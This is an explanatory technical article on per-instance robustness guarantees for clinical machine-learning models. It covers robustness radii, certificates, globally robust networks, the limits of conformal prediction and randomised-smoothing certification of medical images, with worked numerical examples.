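# Per-instance robustness guarantees for deployed clinical machine learning

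## Average performance and the individual patient

Clinical machine learning uses models built from past patient data to support decisions about care. Such a model may estimate the risk of death from blood results, sort chest X-rays into normal and abnormal, set an insulin dose or answer a doctor's question. Developers usually report a model's average performance over a set of test patients. A per-instance robustness guarantee applies only to one patient's input. It guarantees that the model's decision will stay the same if that input changes a little, for example because a second blood sample reads slightly higher, the X-ray comes out darker or the doctor words the question differently.

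Good average performance does not guarantee a stable recommendation for each patient. Suppose a hospital tests two models on the same 1,000 patients, repeating each patient's measurements many times and counting how often the recommendation changes, say from "treat" to "do not treat". Under the first model, every patient's recommendation changes in 2% of the repeats. Under the second, the recommendation changes in every repeat for 20 patients and never changes for the other 980. The average flip rate is 2% for both models, or 20 flips per 1,000 tests. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) defines a model's overall robustness as the mean of a probability computed separately for each input. Any set of individual rates with the same mean therefore gives the same overall figure.

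Other summaries can separate the two models, but which model looks better depends on the summary. Flip rates by subgroup help only if the fragile patients cluster. If all 20 belong to a group of 40 dialysis patients, that group has a flip rate of 50%, but if they are scattered, every subgroup has a rate near 2%. When patients are ranked by their own flip rate, the second model looks better at the 95th percentile (0% against 2%) and far worse at the 99th (100% against 2%). The highest flip rate for any single patient is 2% under the first model and 100% under the second.

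The ranking can also reverse. *PSF-Med* (2026), a test of medical models that answer questions about images, counts a question as flipped if at least one rewording changes the answer. Under that rule, the first model scores 18% with ten independent repeats per patient (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18) and 87% with a hundred, while the second stays at 2%. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the testers counted flips and which patients they included. The choice of counting method mattered less in *PSF-Med*, where, on 500 questions, the rate of disagreement between pairs of wordings correlated at 0.94 with the at-least-one rate and ranked the models in the same order.

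Real models show the same kind of hidden difference. Pathology foundation models are large networks that turn images of tissue into lists of numbers, which other models use to make a diagnosis. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) gives every image its own margin. The margin is positive when an image lies closer to images with the same diagnosis from other hospitals than to images with a different diagnosis from its own hospital. On 20,400 images, the models Virchow2 and CONCH both had a median margin of 0.20, but 12.9% of images had a margin of zero or less for Virchow2, compared with 22.5% for CONCH. All 20 pathology models had a negative average margin in their worst tenth of images, and this held on two further datasets. An older pooled score had left out more than half of the images for every model because it was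 undefined for them. The margins describe how a model arranges images, so they don't measure how many patients would get a different diagnosis.

### What a robustness claim has to state

An *instance* is one input to the model, such as one patient's record, image, signal or question at one time. A *perturbation* is a change to an instance that should not change the correct answer, such as slightly darkening an X-ray of a fracture. A real rise in potassium level from 4 to 7 is not a perturbation, because it changes the right treatment. The *perturbation set* contains all the perturbations that a claim covers, for example every change of up to 5 mmHg in blood pressure.

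Many clinical models output a risk and recommend action when that risk is at or above a *decision threshold*. A *flip* is a change in the model's decision. The *robustness radius* of an instance x₀ is the smallest distance ε from x₀ at which a perturbed input x flips the decision.

The claim that a model "is robust" can't be tested unless it names the output that stays stable and the changes it withstands. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) calls these "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". A usable claim would be "for this patient, the advice to start a statin stays the same for every systolic pressure within 5 mmHg of the recorded one". The same model may still give this patient different advice if someone enters the wrong smoking status.

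Stability is also distinct from correctness, since a model that answers "no" to every question never flips. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), extra training reduced the number of chest X-ray questions on which rewording flipped a model's answer from 23 to 7 out of 158. The number of correct answers went from 133 to 130, a difference well within chance. Conversely, a chest X-ray model in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reached 78.7% accuracy even though 74% of its predictions flipped under rewording.

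### Measures for a single patient

Zhao sorts robustness measures by what they determine: whether any harmful change exists within the perturbation set, how far the input can move before one exists, which change does the most damage, and how probable a harmful change is if changes arrive at random. The first three concern the worst case, and only the last concerns chance. Clinical work needs two more measures, one for how sharply the model's output changes with its input and one for how much the output depends on chance differences in training.

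| Measure | Question it answers for one patient | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius | How small a change is enough to flip the decision? | A formula for linear models, otherwise bounds from above and below |
| Local sensitivity | How much does the output change per unit of change in the input? | The slope of the output, or a small test change |
| Probabilistic robustness | How probable is it that a random change leaves the output correct, or unchanged where nobody knows the true answer? | Random draws from a stated distribution of changes |
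| Individual flip rate | In what share of the tested changes did the decision flip? | A count over this patient's repeats or rewordings |
| Refitting instability | How different would the prediction be if developers had trained the model again? | Many retrained models, with the patient's input held fixed |

Probabilistic robustness has two definitions. Zhao compares the model's output after a change to the input with its output before the change. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) compares the output after the change with the true diagnosis. If the model gives a patient the same wrong diagnosis every time, that patient scores 100% on the first definition and 0% on the second.

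A tolerance can turn this probability into a pass or a fail. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) count an instance as a failure when more than a chosen share ρ of perturbations lead to a wrong answer. If all the original decisions of the two hospital models were right, then at ρ = 5% every patient passes under the first model and 20 fail under the second. At ρ = 1%, all 1,000 fail under the first and the same 20 fail under the second. Choosing ρ requires a clinical judgement about how much harm a wrong flip does, which can't be derived mathematically.

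Refitting instability differs from the rest because the patient's data stay fixed while the model changes. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) measure it by the width of the range that holds the middle 95% of a patient's predicted risks across retrained models, and by the share of model pairs that produce different decisions for that patient. Their retrained models perform about equally well on average, so ordinary testing misses the instability.

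### A worked example

Logistic regression, a standard method for clinical risk scores, allows an exact calculation. The model adds up weighted inputs to get the log-odds of the outcome, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the risk. Suppose the model has two inputs, each standardised by its standard deviation across patients, with weights 0.8 and 0.6. The hospital's treatment threshold is a 10% risk, or log-odds of −2.197.

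For a linear score, as Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, set out, the smallest change that flips the decision runs straight to the boundary. Its length is the gap between score and threshold divided by the length of the weight vector:

radius = |log-odds − (−2.197)| / √(0.8² + 0.6²)

The divisor here is exactly 1. Patient A has log-odds of −2.10, a risk of 10.9%, and a radius of 0.10 standard deviations. Patient B has log-odds of −0.70, a risk of 33.2%, and a radius of 1.50. The model recommends treatment for both.

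Suppose the first input is systolic blood pressure, with a standard deviation of 20 mmHg, and only that input changes. A drop of 2.4 mmHg, well within the ordinary variation between two cuff readings, takes patient A below the threshold, while patient B's reading would have to fall by 37 mmHg. If instead each input carries an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, patient A's decision flips about 17% of the time and patient B's practically never.

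Local sensitivity ranks the two patients in the opposite order. Near patient A, the predicted risk changes by at most 9.7 percentage points per standard deviation of input change. Near patient B, it changes by up to 22.2 points because the logistic curve is steeper there. But B's decision is much safer than A's, so a hospital that screened patients by sensitivity alone would wrongly flag B instead of A.

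The radius also depends on choices unrelated to the patient, namely the threshold and the measure of distance. Raising the threshold to 20% changes A's radius to 0.71 and B's to 0.69, and puts A on the untreated side. The formula above uses straight-line distance. If both inputs may instead change at once by up to the same amount, the divisor becomes 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, and A's radius at the 10% threshold shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07. A radius is therefore of little use unless its threshold and measure of distance are reported with it.

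### Bounds and estimates

Neural networks have no such simple formula, so analysts bound the radius from above and below. An attack searches for a perturbation that flips the decision. If it finds one of size 0.4, the radius is at most 0.4. If it finds nothing, a better search might still succeed. A *certificate* is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size flips the decision. That size, the *certified radius*, is a lower bound on the true radius. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) lists three main sources of such bounds: formal verification, which analyses the network's calculations; randomised smoothing, which combines the model's outputs on noisy copies of the input; and Lipschitz networks, which are designed to limit sensitivity to changes in the input. All three are conservative, so the true radius may be well above the certified one.

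The gap between the bounds can be wide. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), which tested ten images of handwritten digits, the certified lower bounds for most kinds of network were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the upper bounds from attacks. Exact verification can close the gap by repeated halving. The verifier tests a size midway between the bounds, then raises the lower bound if it finds a proof or reduces the upper bound if it finds a counterexample, until the two nearly meet. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran this procedure to a precision of 0.001 on 1,000 digit images, which are far easier to verify than CT scans. Their improved method settled the radius for 185 images within the time limit, compared with 160 for the older method.

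A clinician needs to know how the likely measurement error compares with the bounds. Suppose the certified radius is 0.1 and the best attack succeeded at 0.4. An error of up to 0.05 cannot flip the decision. An error of 0.5 might, because the attack found a smaller change that does. For an error of 0.2, the bounds leave open whether a flip is possible.

Sampling estimates how often flips occur but cannot prove anything about the radius, since random draws can miss a rare flip close to the patient's values. Small samples also give imprecise estimates. If a hundred random changes produce no flip, a flip probability of up to about 3% is still plausible at 95% confidence. Under the first hospital model, where every patient's prediction flips 2% of the time, about 13 patients in 100 would show no flips in a hundred repeats.

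Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, point out that one counterexample inside the certified region refutes a certificate but not an average robustness score, which already allows for some failures. They add that a score of 90% under attack gives no information about the inputs whose predictions are easiest to flip.

### What health studies test

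*A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) examined 274 publications up to March 2023. It extracted 526 combinations of medical field, data, model and type of robustness, and sorted them into eight concepts. Changes to the input, such as noise or blur, were the most common at 27%, and imbalanced data was the least common at 3%. Adversarial attacks appeared only in work on deep learning, mostly on images, and only one study tested them on clinical notes. Several of the eight concepts, such as errors in the training labels, concern how developers build a model and have little to do with a small change in one patient's data. The search used terms such as "robust", "noise" and "perturbation" but not "stability", so it probably missed some work on retrained models. The search also predates nearly all the research on medical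 foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that developers adapt to many tasks.

Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, examined more than 50 of those newer models and found no robustness assessment for 31.4%. The most common evidence, for 33.3%, was similar performance across several datasets. Fewer had been tested on data from outside sites (9.8%), deliberately shifted data (5.9%) or synthetic data (3.9%). Xian and colleagues list robustness on single instances among the properties worth testing, and consider it important where a deployment requires a minimum standard for every case. Similar performance across datasets can't establish robustness on single instances, because that test only compares averages. Both of the hospital models with a 2% flip rate could pass it.

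## What can be promised for every input: theorems and limits

If a model always outputs yes or no and its inputs vary continuously, no minimum robustness radius holds for every possible patient. The proof applies to any such model, however accurate.

### The boundary argument

Suppose a model applies a decision threshold to a continuous score, such as a risk. Suppose also that it recommends treatment for some input a but not for another input b, and that every point on the straight line between them is a possible input.

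1. Find the decision at the midpoint of the line.
2. That decision differs from the decision at one of the two ends. Keep the half of the line between that end and the midpoint.
3. Repeat with the half that remains. Its ends still get different decisions, but they are only half as far apart.

If a and b differ only in systolic pressure, at 160 and 120 mmHg, ten rounds leave two inputs 0.04 mmHg apart with opposite recommendations. Enough rounds bring the gap below any positive radius. The two inputs converge to a single point, and because the score is continuous, it must equal the threshold there, so the point lies on the *decision boundary*. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) write in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*: "No useful classifier can be robust everywhere."

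The argument is about possible inputs, so we can't use it to determine how many real patients lie near the boundary. There could be none or thousands.

A graded output avoids the problem. A function is *Lipschitz* with constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that scores can have this property, unlike yes/no decisions, which jump at the boundary. In the earlier two-input risk score, the weight vector has length 1 and the logistic curve is never steeper than 1/4, so a change of 0.1 standard deviations in the input moves the predicted risk by at most 2.5 percentage points. A hospital can promise this bound for every patient if it shows clinicians the risk without a recommendation.

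When inputs are discrete, the halving has to stop. If a system records blood pressure in whole mmHg, no change smaller than 1 mmHg exists, so every input has a radius of at least 1 mmHg. But if a series of 1 mmHg steps leads from a "treat" input to a "do not treat" input, one of those steps must flip the decision. A series of single edits can likewise turn any sentence into any other, so a model that gives different answers to two sentences must change its answer at some single edit, though perhaps only in a garbled sentence that no doctor would type. Brau and colleagues describe text-classifier certificates that count edits this way.

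### Deferral restores a global guarantee

A model that can output "defer" as well as "treat" or "do not treat" can have a guarantee that holds for every input. Suppose it answers only when the input is more than a distance r from the decision boundary, and defers otherwise. A straight line between two inputs with opposite answers must cross the boundary, and each input is more than r from the crossing, so the two are more than 2r apart. No change of up to 2r can then turn "treat" into "do not treat". It can still turn "treat" into "defer", which takes a clinician's time or requires a new measurement. A model that defers on everyone also meets the guarantee, so the guarantee means little unless we also know what share of patients get an answer.

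There is no practical way to directly measure the distance from an input to a neural network's decision boundary. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) instead uses a Lipschitz bound, a known limit on how fast the network's score for each class can change as the input changes. Before answering, the network, called a GloRo Net, uses this bound to check whether any other class could outscore the top class within the chosen radius of the input.

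Suppose the scores are 3.0 for "pneumonia" and 1.0 for "normal", and each can change by at most 2 per unit of change in the image. Within a radius of 0.4, the pneumonia score can fall to 2.2 and the normal score can rise to 1.8, so the answer stands. Within a radius of 0.6, they can reach 1.8 and 2.2, so the network defers. At the 0.4 setting, two images up to 0.8 apart cannot get opposite answers, because their midpoint would lie within 0.4 of both and the network would have to assign it both diagnoses.

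The Lipschitz bound for a whole network is the product of the bounds for its layers. For a network with ordinary training, this product is too large to be useful. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it was on the order of ten million. Leino and colleagues counted a deferral as an error during training, which pushed the network towards smaller bounds, and the bound for their network was about 16. In their results below, the radius is a straight-line distance over all pixel values, which are on a scale from 0 to 1.

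| Images | Radius | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, GloRo Net without deferral | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 95.7% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.58 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 62.8% |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 0.14 | 85.7% | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| Photographs, 200 classes (Tiny-ImageNet) | 0.14 | 35.9% | 35.5% | 22.4% |

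These radii are small. A distance of 0.14 on a CIFAR-10 image is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about two-thirds of a step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. Darkening the whole image by ten steps would exceed that certified radius by a factor of about 15.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained Lipschitz-bounded image models with one to two billion parameters, while most earlier ones had at most 32 million. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, they raised the share of answers that were both correct and certified by up to 8 percentage points at a radius of 1. Language models are harder to bound because they rely on attention layers, which multiply parts of the input by one another and so have no upper limit on their rate of change. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the usual design for language models, with certificates comparable to those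 of convolutional image networks.

A theorem also protects patients only if the software computes the bound correctly. Tobler and colleagues examined the published GloRo code and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a digit classifier while doubling those in the next. This hardly changes the true bound, but the code computed a far smaller one. It then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were correct and certified at a radius of 1.58. They found successful attacks within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. They wrote a replacement and gave a machine-checked proof that its code is correct, though the proof does not cover some rounding issues.

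### Guarantees for confident predictions

The decision to defer can also be based on the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its most probable answer. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) defines a confidence-based guarantee over all pairs of inputs: if the model is confident about one input, every input within a stated distance must get the same decision. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) call this the asymmetric version in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, and add a weaker, symmetric version that requires agreement only when the model is confident about both inputs.

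A model with one standardised input x, whose log-odds equal x, illustrates the difference between the symmetric and asymmetric guarantees. Its confidence exceeds 75% only when x is above 1.10 or below −1.10, so two confident inputs with opposite decisions are at least 2.20 apart, and the symmetric guarantee holds for changes of up to 1.5. The asymmetric guarantee fails because a change of 1.5 can move a confident input from 1.11 to −0.39, which reverses the decision. If the hospital sends every low-confidence case to a clinician, the symmetric guarantee is enough, because nobody acts on the model's decision at −0.39.

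In this small model, confidence rises with distance from the boundary, but this need not hold in a large network. Brau and colleagues show an ordinary image network whose top score leads by 10.2, which corresponds to a confidence above 99.9%, yet a change of about 0.07 to the input flips its decision. A rule like "act only above 90% confidence" therefore gives no robustness guarantee unless someone proves one for that particular network.

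Such proofs are now possible for small networks. The 2024 method handled at most 15 neurons, whereas Athavale and colleagues verified a 500-neuron network that recognises activities such as walking from 561 measurements by a wearable device. With inputs scaled from −1 to 1 and each allowed to change by up to 0.01, they proved the symmetric guarantee at 90% confidence in 11 seconds but found a counterexample to it at 60%. After two hours, they had neither proved nor disproved the asymmetric guarantee at 90%. Guarantees at lower confidence levels generally take longer to verify because they cover more of the input space. For a 300-neuron aircraft collision-avoidance network, the asymmetric proof took 182 seconds at 99% confidence and 6,742 seconds at 70%.

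### What a clean test record can prove

When a proof isn't available, a hospital can test a sample of patients. Suppose it tests 3,000 independent patients and finds no failures, where a failure might be a decision that flips under a 5 mmHg change in blood pressure. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of finding no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.1%. The test therefore rules out higher rates at 95% confidence. It can't rule out a rate of 0.05%, which would mean 500 failures among a million patients. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would require about 300,000 patients without a failure.

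The calculation assumes that the tested patients are a random sample of those the model will serve. Testing 300 patients ten times each doesn't count as testing 3,000 patients. The bound is also much weaker for small groups. If 60 of the 3,000 patients are on dialysis and the model fails on none of them, the test only rules out failure rates above about 5% for dialysis patients.

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, extend this reasoning to every confidence level. They draw a large sample and record the model's confidence and the robustness radius for each input. For any confidence level, they find the smallest radius among the sampled inputs whose confidence is at or above that level. This guarantees that few inputs in the whole population with at least that much confidence have a smaller radius.

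The proof relies on a random sample being large enough to include members of rare groups. If an input has at least a 0.01% chance of belonging to one fixed group, a sample of 53,000 has at most a 0.5% chance of missing that group. Blohm and colleagues need the sample to include a member of every such group defined by a minimum confidence and an upper limit on the radius, which raises the required size to 989,534. Because only two numbers define each group, the required size is the same whether an input has ten measurements or ten million pixels. A sample of that size supports the claim, with 99% confidence, that fewer than 1% of inputs meeting a confidence threshold fall below the stated radius. The claim covers only thresholds that at least 1% of all inputs meet.

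Few hospitals can test a model on a million independent patients. Blohm and colleagues enlarged their sample by adding random noise to existing images. Their guarantees were consistent with new test data in 211 of 230 trials. Many trials measured the robustness radius by adversarial attack, which can overstate it.

The guarantee is also sensitive to changes in the population. If the sampled and deployed populations differ by 0.1% in total variation distance (the largest difference between them in the probability of any event), the 1% bound becomes 12%. At 0.5%, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Two hospitals could plausibly differ by that much.

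*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) makes a similar compromise to save computing time. It replaces a slow-to-compute certificate for each input with a faster substitute and controls how often the substitute fails across test inputs. A hospital can use this to limit the overall number of failures, but a patient has no way of knowing whether their own certificate is wrong.

### Why exact patient profiles resist statistical guarantees

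A similar gap between the average and the individual appears when a model predicts a range for the true outcome. *Conformal prediction* sets the width of such ranges. In its simplest form, developers train a model on some patients and measure its errors on others, say 99 of them. For 95% coverage, they take the 95th smallest error and add it to and subtract it from each new prediction. If a new patient comes from the same population, the error for that patient is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so the range contains the true outcome at least 95% of the time. This holds for any model and any distribution of patients.

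However, the 95% is an average over patients. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who gives each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. If 5% of patients were under 25, the ranges could be wrong for all of them and still be right for 95% of patients overall, as long as they were right for everyone else.

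Patients would prefer 95% coverage for people with exactly their own profile. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the population. As Barber and colleagues restate the result, a method that achieves this coverage for every possible distribution gives ranges of infinite expected length at almost every profile that has zero probability of recurring exactly. Nearly every profile is of this kind when it includes continuous measurements.

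The reason is that data cannot rule out an extreme response at a single point. A patient may have an exact combination of measurements that has never occurred before. A second population could be identical except that people extremely close to this profile react to the drug with a rise of 100 mmHg. The training data would almost certainly look the same in both populations, and so would the range. For the guarantee to hold in the second population, the range must usually include a rise of 100 mmHg. The same reasoning applies to a rise of any size, so the range has to grow without limit.

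Weaker guarantees are limited in much the same way. Barber and colleagues proved that if a method must give 95% coverage within every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients, however the subgroup is defined, it can do essentially no better than giving everyone a 99.5% range, which is usually much wider than a 95% range. Useful guarantees are possible for groups fixed in advance, such as age bands, and for neighbourhoods of similar patients if there are enough data for the number of measurements per patient. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) notes that similar impossibility results hold for the conditional mean and median. The result for the mean applies directly to risk scores, because a patient's true risk is a conditional mean.

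A robustness certificate is still possible for one specific patient because it describes the model's behavior, and every calculation in the model can be inspected. Conformal prediction is instead about the patient's outcome, which depends on a population known only through samples.

### Similar patients and similar treatment

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, applied a Lipschitz condition to fairness. Their rule is that similar people should receive similar treatment:

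D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) measures how different two people are for the task, M(x) gives the probabilities of each decision for person x, and D measures the distance between two sets of probabilities. Suppose a hospital allocates intensive-care beds partly by lottery. If d(x, y) is 0.05 for two patients, their chances of a bed may differ by at most 5 percentage points.

The rule uses probabilities because, with continuous inputs, a fixed yes/no decision would violate it for some pair of nearly identical people. A lottery is easier to defend for allocating scarce beds than for deciding on a prescription, where a clinician would rather see the risk itself. Choosing the distance d is the hard part, because someone has to decide which differences between patients matter medically.

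The same software can check both robustness, which compares a patient's record with altered versions of it, and individual fairness, which compares two real people, because the mathematics is very similar. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) expresses global robustness and a fairness rule as conditions on several inputs at once and adds small helper networks so that existing verification tools can check them.

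### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Many researchers hold that making a classifier more robust lowers its ordinary accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) gave a theoretical example, using data with one strong feature that indicates the right class 95% of the time and many weak features that together indicate it almost perfectly. A classifier needs the weak features to exceed 95% accuracy, but a small shift in all of them makes them indicate the wrong class. They proved that a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy on this data can be right in at most 19% of cases when an attacker can make such shifts.

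Real classes may lie far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. If any two inputs with different correct answers are more than 2r apart, a classifier can achieve both at radius r by giving each input the answer of its nearest known example. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports this separation in standard image datasets at the radii researchers usually test. In a related result, Leino and colleagues proved that whenever local Lipschitz bounds certify a finite set of points, some classifier certifies the same points with a single global bound.

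Even when such a classifier exists, training may not find it. The GloRo Net lost almost 9 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. Brau and colleagues report that the best model trained against attacks on that dataset used 300 million generated images and still reached only 74% accuracy under attack. A fitted trend suggests that this accuracy would plateau at about 90%, and that reaching the plateau would take roughly a billion times as much computing. A milder requirement may reduce accuracy less. Robey and colleagues prove that in certain high-dimensional settings, a classifier that withstands most but not all perturbations can be as accurate as the best possible ordinary classifier.

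Whether a clinical model's classes are separated by a gap probably depends on the task. Scans of a displaced fracture and of intact bone may well be far apart. Patients with a 9.9% and a 10.1% risk of a heart attack are close together, but a treatment threshold of 10% puts them in different classes. No training method can create a gap between those classes, because risk varies continuously across patients.

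A model can also be too stable. Suppose a model advises no urgent treatment at a potassium level of 5.2 mmol/L and has a certified radius of 1.5. The certificate proves that the advice stays the same at 6.7, a level that calls for urgent treatment. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this failure with images of handwritten digits. Small changes made human labellers see a different digit, while models provably robust to changes of that size kept their original answer. Training for more robustness made the problem worse. Ordinary robustness tests miss this failure because they count every unchanged answer as a success. A test for excessive stability would raise the potassium value from 5.2 to 6.7 and count unchanged advice as a failure.

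## Certificates for a single image by randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* works with almost any image classifier, because it only requires running the classifier many times on noisy copies of one image. GloRo Nets and other Lipschitz networks, by contrast, need special design and training. Most later work on randomised smoothing uses the version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019).

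### From votes to a radius

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. The procedure has five steps.

1. Make noisy copies of the X-ray by adding an independent random number to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Run the classifier on 100 copies and note the most common answer, say "pneumonia".
3. Run it on 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get that answer.
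4. Use the count to calculate p, a lower confidence bound on the probability that a noisy copy is classified as "pneumonia". Cohen and colleagues allow a 0.1% chance that this bound is too high.
5. If p is above 1/2, return "pneumonia" with the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 because 99% of draws from a normal distribution fall below the mean plus 2.33 standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58, measured in the same pixel distance as for the GloRo Nets.

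Changing the X-ray by some distance moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. Among all classifiers that label 99% of the original cloud "pneumonia", the one that loses votes fastest has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the move, 2.33 standard deviations from the centre. A move of 0.4, or 1.6 standard deviations, leaves that boundary 0.73 standard deviations away, so 77% of the copies are still labelled "pneumonia". The vote is tied only when the move reaches 0.58. Every other classifier that meets the 99% condition keeps at least as many votes, so the proof does not require analysing the network itself.

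Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed if p is all we know about the classifier. For a linear model, the formula gives the exact robustness radius. Patient B in the earlier risk-score example had a radius of 1.50. With noise of one standard deviation on each input, the model would label 93.3% of noisy copies of B's record "treat", and the formula gives the same radius, Φ⁻¹(0.933) = 1.50.

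Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. That chance comes from the random noise sampled to compute the certificate, not from the choice of patients, so the limit applies to each image separately, however unusual the image is. A hospital that certifies 10,000 images should expect at most about ten wrong certificates.

The guarantee also applies to the smoothed model, which is the majority vote. The original classifier, run once on the clean X-ray, may still change its answer within the radius, so a hospital that wants the guarantee has to use the vote for its diagnoses as well. A short vote of 100 copies took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photograph, but it abstained on 12% of them, compared with 1% for a vote of 10,000. A change inside the certified radius can also bring the vote close to a tie, where a short vote will usually abstain. The certificate therefore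 protects against a switch from "pneumonia" to "normal", but not against a deferral.

### What a radius of 0.58 covers

A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels. If a change of length 0.58 is spread evenly over them, each pixel changes by 0.58/√50,176 = 0.0026, or about two-thirds of a grey level out of 255. The same radius also covers much larger changes to fewer pixels, such as 148 grey levels in one pixel or 15 levels in each of 100 pixels.

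Most differences between two clinical images affect many pixels at once. Darkening the whole X-ray by a single grey level moves it by 0.88, which is outside the radius. A small change in the patient's position can move it much further. If the image contains an edge 200 pixels long, where the brightness jumps by half the scale, moving the patient sideways by one pixel changes 200 pixel values by 0.5 each, a distance of 7.1. The model may well give the same answer after such changes, but the certificate doesn't prove it. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, also warn that distance-based certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. A hospital concerned about exposure and positioning has to test for them directly.

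More noise gives larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. *Certified accuracy* at a given radius is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and certifies at that radius or more. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5, with a model whose ordinary accuracy was 67%. At a radius of 3, with four times as much noise, certified accuracy was 12% and ordinary accuracy 44%. They trained these classifiers on noisy images because networks trained only on clean images often fail on noisy copies.

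The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if every copy gets the same answer, the lower bound p is only 0.001^(1/n) for n copies. With σ = 0.25, this gives the following limits.

| Noisy copies | Largest possible certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.09 |

Cohen and colleagues argue that higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise. If an image has twice as many pixels in each direction, averaging blocks of four pixels halves the noise, so σ and the radius can both double. This helps with changes of a fixed total length, but not with a change to every pixel. The certified change per pixel is the radius divided by the square root of the number of pixels, and both double, so it stays the same. If σ can't rise, the certified change per pixel halves.

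Raising the noise can also stop the smoothed model from ever predicting a class. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) analyses classes that occupy a narrow region of the input space. As σ grows, the certified radius for such a class first rises, then falls to zero, because most noisy copies land outside the region even when the original image is well inside it. A rare disease that shows up only in fine detail could be missed this way, and the image would then receive a certificate for a different answer.

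### Chest X-rays, skin lesions and colonoscopies

The first application to medical image segmentation shows this loss of small structures. A segmentation model labels every pixel, for example as lung or background. In *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) certified such models on five public datasets of chest X-rays, skin lesions and colonoscopy images. They added noise to each image, removed most of it with a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise), and then ran an ordinary segmentation model on the result. Neither model needed retraining, although the diffusion model had been trained on everyday photographs.

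They repeated this 100 times per image and certified a pixel's label if they could show that more than 75% of noisy copies would agree on it. Since Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.67, the radius was 0.67σ for every certified pixel. They also corrected for testing so many pixels at once. They measured accuracy by the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the expert's outline to 1 for a perfect match. The table gives their best model's results on a set of 247 chest X-rays, a fifth of which they kept for testing.

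| Certified radius | Lungs | Heart | Clavicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no noise) | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 |

An earlier method without the diffusion model scored 0.07 for lungs and 0.00 for clavicles at the largest radius, so the denoising step helped a lot. But clavicles are thin, and heavy noise followed by denoising blurs them away. The score for skin lesions at that radius was 0.77, while the score for colonoscopy images was 0.45 at a radius of 0.34. The choice of segmentation model also mattered. On another X-ray dataset, one popular model's score for lungs fell from 0.80 at the smallest radius to 0.04 at the largest.

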